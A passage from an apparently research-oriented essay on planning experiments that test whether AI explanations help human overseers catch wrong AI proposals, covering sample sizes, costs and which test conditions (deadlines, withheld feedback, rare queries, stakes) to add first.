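Comparing the full page with the single line would require slightly more people. The deadline changed the gap between them by 14 points, and detecting a change of that size takes about 320 people per group. Detecting a complete reversal, from plus 15 to minus 15 points, would take only about 75 per group, but no experiment so far suggests effects that large.

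Even fifteen points may be optimistic. Buçinca and colleagues found that difference between the similar-plates and ingredients explanations, but only when the AI was wrong. Adding any explanation to the recommendation raised overall accuracy by six points in their experiment, and the heatmap raised the radiologists' accuracy by five. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which included explanations, that found no significant improvement from providing them.

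Mixing right and wrong proposals further increases the required sample size. If half the proposals are wrong, and an explanation helps by 15 points on those but not at all on the right ones, the overall gain is 7.5 points. Detecting a rise from 60% to 67.5% takes about 640 people per group. Planning the main test around the wrong proposals alone takes fewer people, with 150 per group who see a wrong proposal, or 300 per group in all.

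Experts are rarely available in such numbers. The tumour-cell experiment had 28, which allows two groups of 14. If each person makes one decision, a study of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 47 percentage points or more, such as 27% correct against 74%. Ten decisions each would lower that threshold to about 31 points. Such a study can reveal a disastrous effect or show why people got something wrong, but it can't show which of two reasonable explanations works better.

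Money is a smaller obstacle. At the $20 an hour that Haduong and Smith guaranteed their participants, two-hour sessions would cost $12,000 for 300 people and $48,000 for 1,200. The ten-decision version, with 112 people for an hour each, would cost about $2,200. If the participants were operators paid an assumed $150 an hour, the 300-person study would cost $90,000, plus the simulator. Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers shows that a large company can recruit on this scale.

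A designer who only has to choose between two explanations can also skip the untimed groups and test both explanations under the deadline, which takes 300 people instead of 1,200. The larger study uses all four groups to find out whether tests without a deadline can be trusted.

### Which conditions to add first

When researchers can't afford all five conditions, it makes sense to begin with those that are cheap and likely to change the ranking:

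1. **No outcome feedback.** This costs nothing, since the researchers only have to withhold the answers after training.
2. **A deadline.** A countdown is nearly free, and differences in reading time could easily change the order of the explanations. It should have a real cutoff, and each participant should work either with it or without it, because the habits people form against a clock carry over.
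3. **A single unannounced query.** This raises the number of people from 112 to 300 and lengthens each session. Before paying for it, researchers can look at the first case in existing experiments that randomised the order of cases.
4. **Higher stakes.** Money is easy to add, but its effect is unpredictable and ethics limit the amount. It should come in together with the deadline, since an overseer faces both at once and Haduong and Smith tested them only separately.
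5. **Rarity.** A gap of six months takes six months, and people leave. If 30% drop out, a group of 150 has to start with about 215.

The order of the tests depends on the explanations. If a chart takes practice to read, its designer should test single decisions second. For a designer comparing two short sentences, reading time should cause few problems, and they could also test single decisions second.

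Rarity comes last because it is expensive to study, though no evidence shows that it matters least. Part of its effect may be forgetting, which researchers could study more cheaply by training people and sending the query a day, a week or a month later. If the ranking holds over a month, there is less reason to wait longer, but people may still trust the system differently after a year without a query than after a month.
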